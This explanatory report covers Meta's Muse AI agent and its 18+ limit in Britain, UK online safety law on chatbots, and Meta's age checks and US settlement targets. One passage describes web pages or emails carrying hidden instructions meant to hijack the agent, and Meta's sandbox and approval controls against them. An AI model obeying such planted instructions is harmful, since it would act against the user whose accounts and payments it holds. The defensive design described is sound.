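# The 18+ age limit on Meta's Muse agent in the UK

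## What Muse is and who may use it

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. People give it tasks in ordinary language, and it carries them out in their accounts and on other companies' websites. It sends email, fills in forms, books travel and pays for shopping. Meta released Muse to people aged 18 and over in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 24 November. Faisal (2026) reported on launch day, in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*, that British adults can use it through apps for iPhone and Android, on the website muse.ai and inside WhatsApp. Basic use is free.

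A chatbot responds to a message with text, such as suggested wording for a reply to a colleague's work email, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent can in principle read the colleague's email, work out what the user would probably want to say, and send the reply itself.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks Muse to find a waterproof jacket for under £80 and buy it. A chatbot would suggest a few jackets, perhaps with links, and leave the shopping to the user, but Muse looks for the jacket itself. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code within hours of the US launch, found that it has two ways of doing this. It can open shops' websites in its own browser, which is slow and breaks easily but works almost anywhere. It can also pull listings with exact product data from the catalogue of Shopify, a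 company whose software runs many online shops.

Payment also depends on the shop. On an ordinary website Muse types card details into the checkout form, much as a person would. With Shopify's shops it exchanges data directly with the seller's systems. Where a site already takes payments through the company Stripe, Muse can use Stripe's digital wallet, Link. In every case the user first sees a request with two choices, Allow or Deny, and can also refuse all of these routes and finish the purchase by hand on the shop's site. (Kaziukėnas was looking at the American release, so some of this may have changed by the time Muse reached Britain.)

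If the user taps Allow and Link pays, Link generates a single-use card number, and the shop never receives the real card number. Muse then adds the purchase to a log of everything it has done, which the user can open.

When a reporter tried Muse in Singapore, it booked a restaurant table easily but failed to cancel it because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking site. It also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed. *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) describes both mishaps and adds that some large companies, including Amazon and Delta Air Lines, block outside agents altogether.

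### The parts that matter for age

Each user gets a virtual machine, a walled-off computer that exists as software on Meta's servers. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes it as a Linux machine with a browser and enough storage and memory for real work. It holds the user's files and the data and passwords for every service the user connects, and no other user's agent can access it. Muse runs on this machine rather than in the phone app, so it carries on with a task after the user closes the app.

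Meta runs the Muse agent in a sealed compartment of the machine because the agent has to read web pages and emails, some of which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. The security programs run outside the compartment, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Sheasha, a vice-president in Meta's AI division, acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes. Meta designed the system on the assumption that an attack may be under way, and tries to limit the damage.

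A 15-year-old who got past the age limit and connected everything would have their mail, calendar, files and a record of their requests on a single machine. In September Meta promised a version for later in 2026, Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta cannot look inside. That would improve privacy, but it would also make it harder for Meta to notice an underage user from what they tell Muse.

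Sentinel, one of the programs outside the compartment, controls what leaves the machine. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse cannot override the decision. The user normally has to approve sending an email or buying something, but not ordinary browsing. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving without thinking, which defeats the purpose of asking them.

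Users can also set limits in advance. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, or grant a permission for one task, one transaction or a fixed period. These settings control what Muse does. When somebody taps Allow, Meta learns that a person with access to the account agreed to the purchase, but not how old that person is.

Stored logins raise a related problem, because a shop or booking site treats Muse as the account holder, with whatever date of birth the account has on file, true or false. Muse can sign in with the user's password without seeing it, because the credentials stay in secure storage outside the agent's reach. Muse also can't see passwords that the user types into its browser. This protects the user if someone tricks the agent. Link's one-time card has a similar effect to stored logins, since the shop receives a valid card number that contains no information about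 who asked for the purchase.

Muse remembers details that a user mentioned only once and brings them up when they seem useful. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch announcement, gives domestic examples: Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and it remembers which friends have dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell Muse to forget something, and they can read and edit its memory files directly. Meta says it does not share conversations, or anything else on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. It may use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

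Memory also allows Muse to start a conversation. During the Singapore test, it watched the weather forecast and sent reminders to take an umbrella. It found a foreign trip in the reporter's phone calendar and, without being asked, pointed out the visa rules for business travel and the digital arrival card. According to PPC Land's account of their design notes, Meta's designers set a high threshold for such messages. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* explains that users can adjust how proactive Muse is. Still, a child who opens a chatbot has at least chosen to open it, whereas Muse can write first, using a fair amount of information about the person.

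### The rollout and the limit of 18

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and announced its launch in Canada on 18 September, in a post on X quoted in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026). Koh gives 8 September for both countries, but reports from that day mention a launch only in the US, so the later date for Canada looks right. By 22 October, more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). Meta then launched Muse in Japan on 23 October, Singapore on 28 October and the UK on 24 November. The European Union appears to be next. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed on 30 November that Meta had given notice of a launch there, and Muse has since begun to appear in app stores in Germany and Romania, though *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the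 European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) notes that Meta has not yet announced the launch.

Muse has had an age limit since it launched in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, covered that launch on 8 September and describes Muse in its opening sentence as a product "for people 18 and over". Muse reached Britain eleven weeks later, so Meta did not write the limit for the British launch, whatever effect it has under British law.

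Meta's launch announcement does not mention an age limit, and its headline calls Muse an agent "Built for Everyone". The Associated Press report includes the 18+ limit, but neither source gives a reason for it. Any reason inferred from the list of things Muse can do would be a guess.

### Muse and Meta AI

Meta also runs a general chatbot, Meta AI, which is easy to confuse with Muse. Meta AI answers questions and holds conversations. Its minimum age is lower than Muse's, so teenagers can use it.

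Muse is easily confused with Muse Spark, the family of AI models it runs on. Meta released the first Muse Spark model in April 2026, five months before the agent. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes that first model as the one that "powers Meta AI". In its launch announcement for Muse, Meta named Muse Spark as the model behind the agent too, but did not specify which version, so Meta AI and Muse may not use exactly the same model at any given moment.

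A 16-year-old may talk to a Muse Spark model through Meta AI but may not use Muse, although both products use models from the same family. Muse adds a private machine, stored passwords, the means to pay and the ability to keep working unattended. The 18+ rule keeps teenagers away from an agent that can act for them, but does not cover what Meta's models may discuss with them.

### Four ways of establishing age

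The 18+ limit is only as effective as the method used to check users' ages. Payment won't screen out under-18s, because nobody needs a subscription to start using Muse, and Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. Age assurance is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age, or whether the user is over a given age. There are four main kinds.

Self-declaration means that the user states an age and nobody checks it. For example, a brewery's website may ask visitors for their date of birth before it lets them in. A 14-year-old can get past this in a few seconds by entering an earlier date.

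Age verification compares the user with a record, such as an identity document. A shopper buying wine might show a driving licence, and someone online might photograph theirs. Verification can be very accurate, but it requires a document that some adults don't have and others would rather not give to a technology company.

Age estimation judges age from a physical feature, usually the face. Under the Challenge 25 scheme, British shops ask for identification from anyone buying alcohol who looks younger than 25, although the legal age is 18. The cashier estimates the customer's age by looking at their face, then verifies it by checking their identification. The scheme leaves a seven-year margin because people are bad at telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Estimating age from a selfie with software is also difficult near the age limit, so a service that does this has to decide how wide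 a margin to leave.

Age inference estimates a user's age from what their account contains and how they use it. If an account lists its owner as 21 but a dozen friends post "happy 15th birthday" on it, software can infer that the owner is 15. Contacts and patterns of use can also indicate age. Users don't have to do anything, which makes inference convenient for a company that already holds years of their activity, but a new account provides much less evidence.

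## UK online safety rules for AI chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Whether a service in Britain must use any of these methods depends on the kind of service. The main law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. The government had introduced the bill in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its categories fit websites much better than chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. The Act's duties have taken effect in stages, and in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects the last of them by mid-2027.

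The Act sets no general minimum age for using the internet or a chatbot. It places safety duties on three kinds of service, and those duties do not apply to a chatbot that belongs to none of them.

### Three kinds of service

On a user-to-user service, one user can come across something that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. Social media sites, forums and dating apps all qualify. Nobody actually has to share anything, because the test is whether the service makes it possible. A message board with no posts on it is still a user-to-user service. (The Act exempts a few services, including email and ordinary text messaging.)

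A search service is, or includes, a search engine, which the Act defines as a tool for searching more than one website or database. Google and Bing are examples. The search box on a retailer's own site doesn't count, because it searches only that site.

The third kind is a service whose provider publishes pornography itself, rather than hosting what users upload. Pictures, video and audio count, but text alone does not. Machine-generated material can count too. The Act treats whoever offers an automated tool as controlling the content it generates, so the operator of a pornographic image generator is responsible for the images it produces.

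The rules cover a service of any kind only if it also has a link with the UK, such as a significant number of users there, though its provider can be anywhere. Ofcom expects services that belong to more than one category to meet the duties of each.

User-to-user and search services have had to tackle illegal content since March 2025. Since late July 2025, services that children are likely to use have also had to protect them from some legal material, such as posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Providers of pornography must keep under-18s away from it with highly effective age checks.

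### Why a private chat can fall outside the Act

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, and it answers from what its model learned in training. No other user can see the exchange, so the chatbot is not a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act. The Act can treat a bot as a user, but not if the service's provider controls it. The chatbot is not a search service either, because it didn't search any websites or databases. If it also can't produce pornographic pictures, video or audio, it falls outside all three categories of service that the Act regulates.

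Ofcom's December 2025 explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, gives the same three conditions. A chatbot that meets all three is outside the Act, regardless of the subject of conversation or the user's age. Because text alone does not count as pornography for this purpose, even a chatbot built for sexual conversation can fall outside the Act if it produces only text.

Small changes to a product can bring it within the Online Safety Act. If the company adds a group chat, or lets people publish chatbot characters for others to talk to, users can encounter each other's content. If the chatbot starts searching several websites before it answers, it becomes a search tool. A legal analysis on Mondaq distinguishes freestanding chatbots such as ChatGPT from platforms like Character.AI, where people create or personalise their own. It also discusses bots that users run on a social network.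 The Act treats what such a bot posts as the user's own content.

Two chatbots that run on the same model can therefore have quite different legal duties.

### The children's access assessment

A user-to-user or search service has to carry out the children's duties only if children, meaning anyone under 18, are likely to use it. Each provider decides this through a children's access assessment and must keep a written record of the result.

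The provider first asks whether children can get into the service. Under the Act, it may answer no only if it uses age verification or age estimation and, as a result, children are "not normally able" to get in. In its guidance, Ofcom interprets this as highly effective age assurance, together with a control that blocks people who fail the check. The word "normally" allows for the occasional child who gets past the checks. A provider without such checks has to accept that children can get in, even if its terms ban them.

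The provider then has to ask whether a significant number of children already use the service, or whether it is of a kind likely to attract that many. Either is enough. The Act doesn't set a figure for "significant", but a small number can qualify if it makes up a large enough share of the service's UK users. When assessing whether children already use the service, the provider must look at evidence of who actually uses it, regardless of its intended customers. Ofcom suggests judging whether a service is likely to attract children by considering whether its content or design appeals to them, whether it benefits them, and whether they are part of the company's commercial strategy.

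A forum for people who restore old motorcycles might have 40,000 British members and a rule that members must be 18, but no age checks to keep children out. The owner might conclude from usernames, posts about school and complaints from parents that about 2,000 members are probably under 18. That number would be hard to call insignificant, so the forum would have to carry out the duties to protect children. If the owner found almost no teenagers, and nothing about the forum seemed likely to attract them, the owner could record that and carry on without taking on those duties. The owner could also skip the count by installing a highly effective age check.

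Existing services had until 16 April 2025 to finish their first assessment, and new services have three months. Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year. They must also repeat it before making a significant change to the service, or when they see evidence that more children are using it or that the age checks have become less effective. If a provider never does the first assessment, the Act treats the service as one that children are likely to use.

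Under the Online Safety Act, a service that children are likely to use must assess and reduce the risks to them. This may mean checking ages for particular content or making the whole service suitable for children. A company can also deal with these duties by closing the service to under-18s, but the Act doesn't normally require this.

### Which age checks count

Ofcom published its guidance on highly effective age assurance in January 2025. A method has to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. An accurate method performs well in tests. A robust one still works in ordinary conditions, including when a teenager holds an adult's photograph up to the camera. A reliable method gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and a fair one does not work much worse for some groups than for others. Ofcom has set no numerical pass mark for any of the four criteria, so a company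 has to make its own case that a method is good enough.

The guidance lists seven methods that can be highly effective if a service uses them properly:

- **Photo-ID matching:** the user uploads an identity document and a picture of their face, and software compares the two.
- **Facial age estimation:** the user supplies a selfie or video.
- **Credit cards:** people in the UK must be 18 to hold one, so a working card is evidence of an adult.
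- **Open banking:** the user allows their bank to confirm that they are over 18.
- **Mobile network checks:** British networks block adult sites until the customer proves their age, so a phone without the block probably belongs to an adult.
- **Digital identity services:** the user keeps proof of age in an online wallet and shares it when a service asks.
- **Email-based estimation:** a checking company looks at where someone has used an email address, for example with a mortgage lender.

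Self-declaration is not an acceptable age check, and under the Act a user's statement of age alone is neither age verification nor age estimation. A company also can't rely on a clause in its terms that restricts the service to adults. Debit cards are unacceptable because children can hold them, as is any other payment method open to under-18s. A request to "add a card" could therefore pass or fail depending on which cards the service accepts.

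The list is not exhaustive. The email method is the only form of age inference on it, and a company that wants to rely on its users' behaviour or contacts would have to show that its system meets the four criteria.

### Ofcom's approach to chatbots

Ofcom first explained how the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots on 8 November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). By then, an American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. People had also used chatbots to create "virtual clones" of real individuals, according to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024).

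Ofcom's letter explained which AI products the existing categories already included, without making new law. AI-generated text, pictures and video that users share on a user-to-user service count as user-generated content, like anything else they post. AI tools that search more than one website or database are search services, as the Jersey Evening Post also reported in *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools*.

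The children's duties took effect in July 2025 and applied only to chatbots already within the Act. Ofcom's December explainer was more explicit about this gap than the letter had been, stating that some chatbots were not regulated and that only the government and Parliament could change Ofcom's powers.

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok was built into a social network, which is plainly a user-to-user service. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) contrasts this case with standalone chatbots, which do not fit neatly into the Act's definitions.

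Ofcom's enforcement of age checks has mostly concerned pornography. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. This case could be more useful to other services, because Pornhub already checks ages and Ofcom has to decide whether its checks are good enough.

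The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the largest technology companies, the limit is billions of pounds. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses to stop serving an offender or to block access to its site. Actual fines have been much smaller. By June 2026, Ofcom had launched more than 100 investigations and imposed a little over £4 million in fines in total.

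### What changed in 2026

On 15 February the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, that would let ministers require chatbots outside the Online Safety Act to protect their users from illegal content. On 18 March the House of Lords backed tougher amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation to prosecution, and it is unclear how much of the Lords' version survived.

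The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. It adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers make regulations extending the rules on illegal content to more AI services. Companies that broke those rules could face penalties of up to 10% of revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Osborne Clarke says the Act also creates offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

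On the day the legislation passed, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be" brought into scope. They were not yet in scope because a power to make regulations changes nothing for a chatbot until a minister uses it. Asked in June about protections for children, a minister told the UK Parliament (2026) that the existing Act covered "some AI chatbots". There was no sign of regulations under section 216A by early December. The power concerns illegal content and sets no minimum age.

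The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which also became law at the end of April, adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act. While the proposal was before Parliament, CMS, another law firm, described it as a broad power to prevent or restrict children's access to specified internet services. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve regulations made under the section before they take effect.

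On 15 June, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, ministers explained how they meant to use this power. In its progress statement *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to ban social media companies from serving under-16s. Under-18s would also lose access to any chatbot whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to everyone without an age check, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to reach sexually explicit features. The chatbot rules were milder than many parents and children wanted, as more than 90% of parents who responded and 66% of children had supported a minimum age.

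The full government response, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), followed in July under the same title. It promised regular compulsory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots. Experts will advise on their length and frequency. Chatbots for business use or customer service will be exempt, but the regulations will have to define these categories exactly. The department also threatened to ban children from some chatbots that give harmful mental health advice if other measures fail.

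According to the same response, the Act already covers most of the chatbots that are most popular with children. That's plausible, since popular chatbots often search the web or let people share what they make. It also means the gap is mainly in less popular products, though children may well turn to those if the larger companies become stricter.

In September the government promised another law, on phones and tablets. Lisa Nandy, the minister now responsible for online safety, told the Commons that it would require major technology platforms to build protections for children into devices. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that the aim is to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Nandy said the government would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first. The law could mean that more devices hold information about their owner's age, though the promise was not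 about chatbots.

The social media ban is further along. Ofcom had to decide which checks can distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is harder than checking for 18 because few 15- and 16-year-olds have a credit card or a driving licence. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. The assessment does not replace the guidance on checks at 18. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reported that Ofcom had backed four kinds of check and that many adults would have to complete them too. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks*, also treated the assessment as preparation for the ban.

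The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) suggests that many adults could avoid a new check if they have an account more than 16 years old, a credit card attached to their account, or an email address that has already been age-verified. The government does not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp in the ban. It planned to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026, to take effect in spring 2027.

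The measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Minimum age | Age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to extend illegal-content rules to more chatbots | Enacted, apparently unused | None | None |
| Offences for AI tools that make intimate or child abuse images | Enacted | None | None |
| Power to restrict children's access to online services | Enacted, first regulations due by end of year | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations |
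| Social media ban | Proposed for spring 2027 | 16 | Required |
| Limits on sexual companion chatbots | Proposed | 18 | Required |
| Limits on sexual features in general chatbots | Proposed | 18 for those features | Required for those features |
| Compulsory breaks from chatbots | Proposed | None | Not yet specified |
| Nudity protections on phones and tablets | Legislation promised | None | Not yet specified |

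Ofcom is also revising its codes of practice, which set out steps services can take to comply with the Act. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains draft changes that reached the Secretary of State on 16 November. The changes were still in draft in early December. The codes apply only to services the Act already regulates.

### Too weak or too intrusive

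In October, Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first in a series that the Act requires at least every three years. The share of children who encountered harmful content online did not change significantly in the first nine months of the children's duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). People who find the rules too weak can cite this result, though nine months is a short time in which to judge a law of this size, and the figure doesn't separate chatbots from other services.

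Children have taken up chatbots faster than adults. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts adult use at two thirds and reports that both groups use chatbots for companionship. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same day. A companion chatbot may work without other users or a web search, so it is the kind of product most likely to fall outside the Act's definitions.

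Some groups in the government's consultation wanted chatbots' duties to depend on the risks they pose rather than the category they fall into. A company would then have to consider how its chatbot might harm a child even if nobody else could see the conversation. SWGfL, an online safety charity, also wants a stronger Online Safety Act that pays more attention to how companies design their services. But it opposes blanket bans, which it thinks create an illusion of safety while leaving harmful designs in place.

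Age limits are easy to get round when nobody enforces them. DSIT's July response cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check. The most common method was giving a false date of birth, which 13% of those aged 9 to 16 had done. Another 9% had used someone else's account. Better checks at sign-up would stop most false dates of birth, but would do little to stop a child using the account of a parent who has passed the check.

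The main privacy objection is that a service cannot identify children without also checking adults. Millions of people entitled to use a site would have to give a document, a face scan or banking information to a company they may never have heard of. Those records could leak, or someone could use them to link a person to what they read or say online. The risk seems worse with chatbots than with many websites, since people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for civil liberties online, has published a critical guide to the Act and its effects on users' rights.

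The sharpest dispute in 2026 was over whether to restrict VPNs to adults, as some people wanted. VPNs hide a user's location, so they can make a British user appear to be in a country without age checks. Kape Technologies, which owns several VPN brands, objected that a restriction would affect the privacy of millions of legitimate adult users and create new security weaknesses. Kape has a commercial interest, but the child-protection charity NSPCC agreed that a ban would take privacy protections from children without making them much safer. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that an age check could defeat the purpose of a privacy tool.

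The government has accepted part of this argument. It decided not to age-gate VPNs or general-purpose chatbots, and it asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy and data security when assessing age checks. It also relies on data protection law to control what checking companies do with people's information. But it expects more adults to prove their age, and notes that 81% of respondents to its parents' consultation agreed that adults should do so more often if it makes children safer. In the full consultation, 63% agreed. Neither figure comes from a random sample, and people may feel differently when a website asks for their passport.

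Others object to how the government is making the rules. The original amendment on chatbots would have let ministers amend any part of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and a critic quoted by Tech Policy Press thought these powers were too broad for their purpose. Ministers want to use regulations because the technology changes every few months and regulations are much quicker to make than a new Act of Parliament. But members of Parliament normally have to accept or reject regulations as a whole, so they would have little say over details such as which chatbots have to check ages.

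## Meta's age checks and teenage users, 2022 to 2026

Meta began testing age checks on Instagram in June 2022, sixteen months before the Online Safety Act became law. Until then, Instagram had relied on users to state their own age. The test targeted teenagers who posed as adults by changing the date of birth in their account settings. Instagram made anyone whose listed age was under 18 prove their age before changing it to 18 or over.

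Meta gave some results later that year, when it brought the same checks to Facebook Dating in the United States. Finkle reported in *Bringing Age Verification to Facebook Dating* that Meta had stopped 96% of the teenagers who tried to change their date of birth on Instagram from under 18 to 18 or over. Of the people who saw the options for proving their age, 81% chose a video selfie.

### What the 96% figure counts

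The figure covers only teenagers who had already given Instagram a date of birth that made them under 18. A teenager who claims to be 25 when signing up has no reason to change the date later, and so never has to go through the age check.

Suppose 1,000 15-year-olds want adult accounts. If 900 of them lie at sign-up, they have what they want within a minute. The other 100 gave their real date of birth and now try to change it, and Instagram stops 96 of them. Meta can correctly report a 96% success rate, although 904 of the 1,000 teenagers have adult accounts. (The split between the two groups is invented. The real one could be better or worse, and the 96% would be the same.)

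Finkle also doesn't separate teenagers who failed a check from those who gave up when asked for a selfie. Both groups keep their under-18 accounts, which is what Meta wanted, but combining them makes the figure weak evidence of how well the selfie software can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

To find the 900 who lied at the start, Meta needed a reason to suspect people who had never touched their date of birth.

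### How Meta infers age

Meta's age inference system looks for signs that a user is younger than their stated age. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the signs the system uses on Instagram. Some are in the text of posts, such as mentions of school or a birthday party. The system also looks at who a person's friends are, which posts they like or linger over, and when they log in, since someone who is never online during school hours may well be at school.

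None of these clues proves much on its own, so the system has to combine many of them into one judgement. Teachers are also offline during lessons and post about school, and a parent may post about a child's 13th birthday.

Meta also analyses the photographs people post for cues such as height and bone structure. The company says this is not facial recognition, and Tubefilter (2026) makes the same distinction. Facial recognition matches a face to a particular person, whereas Meta's system estimates roughly how old someone in the picture looks without identifying them.

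Other companies also infer age, including YouTube, which uses viewing history. OpenAI guesses the ages of ChatGPT users from how they use it and gives those it takes for minors a restricted version, according to a report by the news agency AFP in Gulf News, *Meta’s teen crackdown hinges on a system nobody trusts* (2026). OpenAI has delayed this system for months in the European Union, where the law tightly limits the tracking of minors.

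Meta moves people who seem to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts, which come with restrictions and parental controls. If an account seems to belong to a child under 13, Meta deactivates it until the owner proves they are at least 13, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta announces new age-verification safeguards, but the kids aren’t having it*.

Facebook Dating is a closer precedent for Muse than Instagram is, because it too is only for adults. When Meta introduced age checks there, it asked for proof only from people its software flagged as possibly under 18. A 17-year-old who gave an adult date of birth and left few other clues to their age might therefore never have seen a check.

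### The selfie or identity check

Facebook Dating users who are asked to prove their age can record a video selfie or upload an identity document. If they record a selfie, Meta sends one still image from the video to Yoti, a British company that specialises in age checks. Yoti's software estimates the person's age from their face and returns the estimate to Meta. According to Finkle, the image is deleted immediately and the software cannot tell who the person is.

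Finkle wrote in 2022 that if a user uploaded a document instead, Meta would encrypt it and let the user manage how long it was saved. Ortutay reported that by September 2026 Meta was promising to delete identity documents within 30 days.

Neither check establishes who will use the account afterwards, so a 15-year-old with an obliging older brother can pass.

Selfie checks have spread well beyond Meta. Roblox, a gaming site popular with children, requires one from anybody who wants to chat. Some Roblox users have complained of wrong age estimates, and some experts doubt that the technology works as well for women or for certain racial and ethnic groups.

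### The expansions of May and November 2026

In May 2026 Meta extended its automatic detection of teenagers to Facebook in the United States, and to Instagram in Brazil and the 27 countries of the European Union. Days earlier, EU regulators had concluded that Meta was not doing enough to keep children off Facebook and Instagram.

On 9 November, Holt (2026) reported in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* that Meta would also use the technology more on Facebook and Threads, its text-based social network. By then, Meta had a legal reason to improve the technology, at least in the United States.

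### The settlement with US states

In 2023 a group of American states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children, misled families about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later with a settlement in which Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

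Reports put the sum at either $17 billion or $18 billion because they count different agreements. The main one, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for a little over $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) add the two to get roughly $18 billion. Both totals are maximums. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the states will receive the money over ten years.

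The agreement limits under-18s to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and blocks them from most features between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent lifts the restriction. Enforcing these limits depends on knowing who is under 18. Within a year, Meta has to apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states, including adults. A new user who hasn't gone through a check after 14 days gets a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

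The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reviewed the agreement clause by clause. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026) suggests that some adults with old accounts may not have to do anything to prove their age, since a Facebook account more than 18 years old is very unlikely to belong to a child. The British government has had a similar idea for its social media ban.

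Meta must also limit how many times a person can attempt an age check, and watch for users who seem to have cheated. If someone passes as an adult but then behaves like a 14-year-old, Meta has to ask for another check or treat the account as a teenager's.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's data, systems and staff will review all this, report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. Meta must also test its age checks every year. Most of the obligations last ten years, but they cover only Facebook and Instagram, and only in the participating states and territories. The settlement does not cover British teenagers, but they may benefit if Meta finds it easier to run one system everywhere than to keep a better one for Americans.

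### The accuracy targets

The settlement sets ceilings on the false adult rate, the share of under-18s whom a check wrongly passes as adults. Methods that Meta buys from other companies, or copies closely, have to meet stricter ceilings than methods it develops itself:

| Type of method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | One year | 3% | 10% |
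| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

Facial age estimation belongs in the first row, even if Meta builds its own version. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the looser ceilings apply only to methods that work differently from those on the market. Meta's analysis of posts and friendships could presumably qualify for them.

The rates exclude what the agreement calls "method circumvention". A 15-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult counts towards the 3%, but not one who gets through with a fake moustache or someone else's face. The share of teenagers who end up with adult accounts can therefore be well above the ceilings.

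New York's social media regulations divide their targets more finely by age. They allow age checks to mistake up to 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds for adults, but only 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds. New York also counts inconclusive checks as errors and expects companies to detect 98% of attempts to cheat.

These are all upper limits, not measurements of what any system achieves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation independently and published the first results of its current programme in May 2024. It found that accuracy varied with the software, the quality of the picture, and the person's age, sex and region of birth. No program was consistently the best. Because NIST tested only estimates made from faces, its results don't show how well Meta can infer age from posts and friends. The results are also more than two years old, which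 is a long time in this field.

### One thousand 17-year-olds

If 1,000 17-year-olds each attempted a check once, without cheating, up to 100 could pass as adults under the settlement's 10% ceiling. If Meta used only its own methods, the first-year ceiling would be 14%, and up to 140 could pass.

In fact, 150 could pass and Meta could still meet even the 10% target, because the settlement combines 16- and 17-year-olds. If Meta checked equal numbers of each and passed 5% of the 16-year-olds and 15% of the 17-year-olds, the combined rate would be 10%. New York's separate ceilings would also allow these rates.

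A company can reduce the number of under-18s who pass by raising the pass mark, so that a face has to look 20 or 22 rather than 18. British shops do the same with Challenge 25. The check then wrongly refuses more young adults, and the settlement sets no limit on these refusals.

The table illustrates the trade-off by assuming that the software's estimates form a bell curve around a person's real age, with about two thirds of them within two years of it. This assumption isn't based on measurements of Yoti's software or anyone else's, but with a pass mark of 20 it produces a false adult rate close to the settlement's 10%. The results are approximate, cover 1,000 people of each age, and treat everyone as halfway between birthdays.

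| Pass mark | 17-year-olds passed | 18-year-olds refused | 20-year-olds refused | 25-year-olds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 18 | 400 | 400 | 110 | 0 |
| Looks 20 | 110 | 770 | 400 | 3 |
| Looks 22 | 10 | 960 | 770 | 40 |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 20 keeps out nearly 300 more of the 17-year-olds, but also refuses 370 more of the 18-year-olds and 290 more of the 20-year-olds. With a pass mark of 22, hardly any 17- or 18-year-olds get through. More accurate software would improve every column but could not remove the trade-off.

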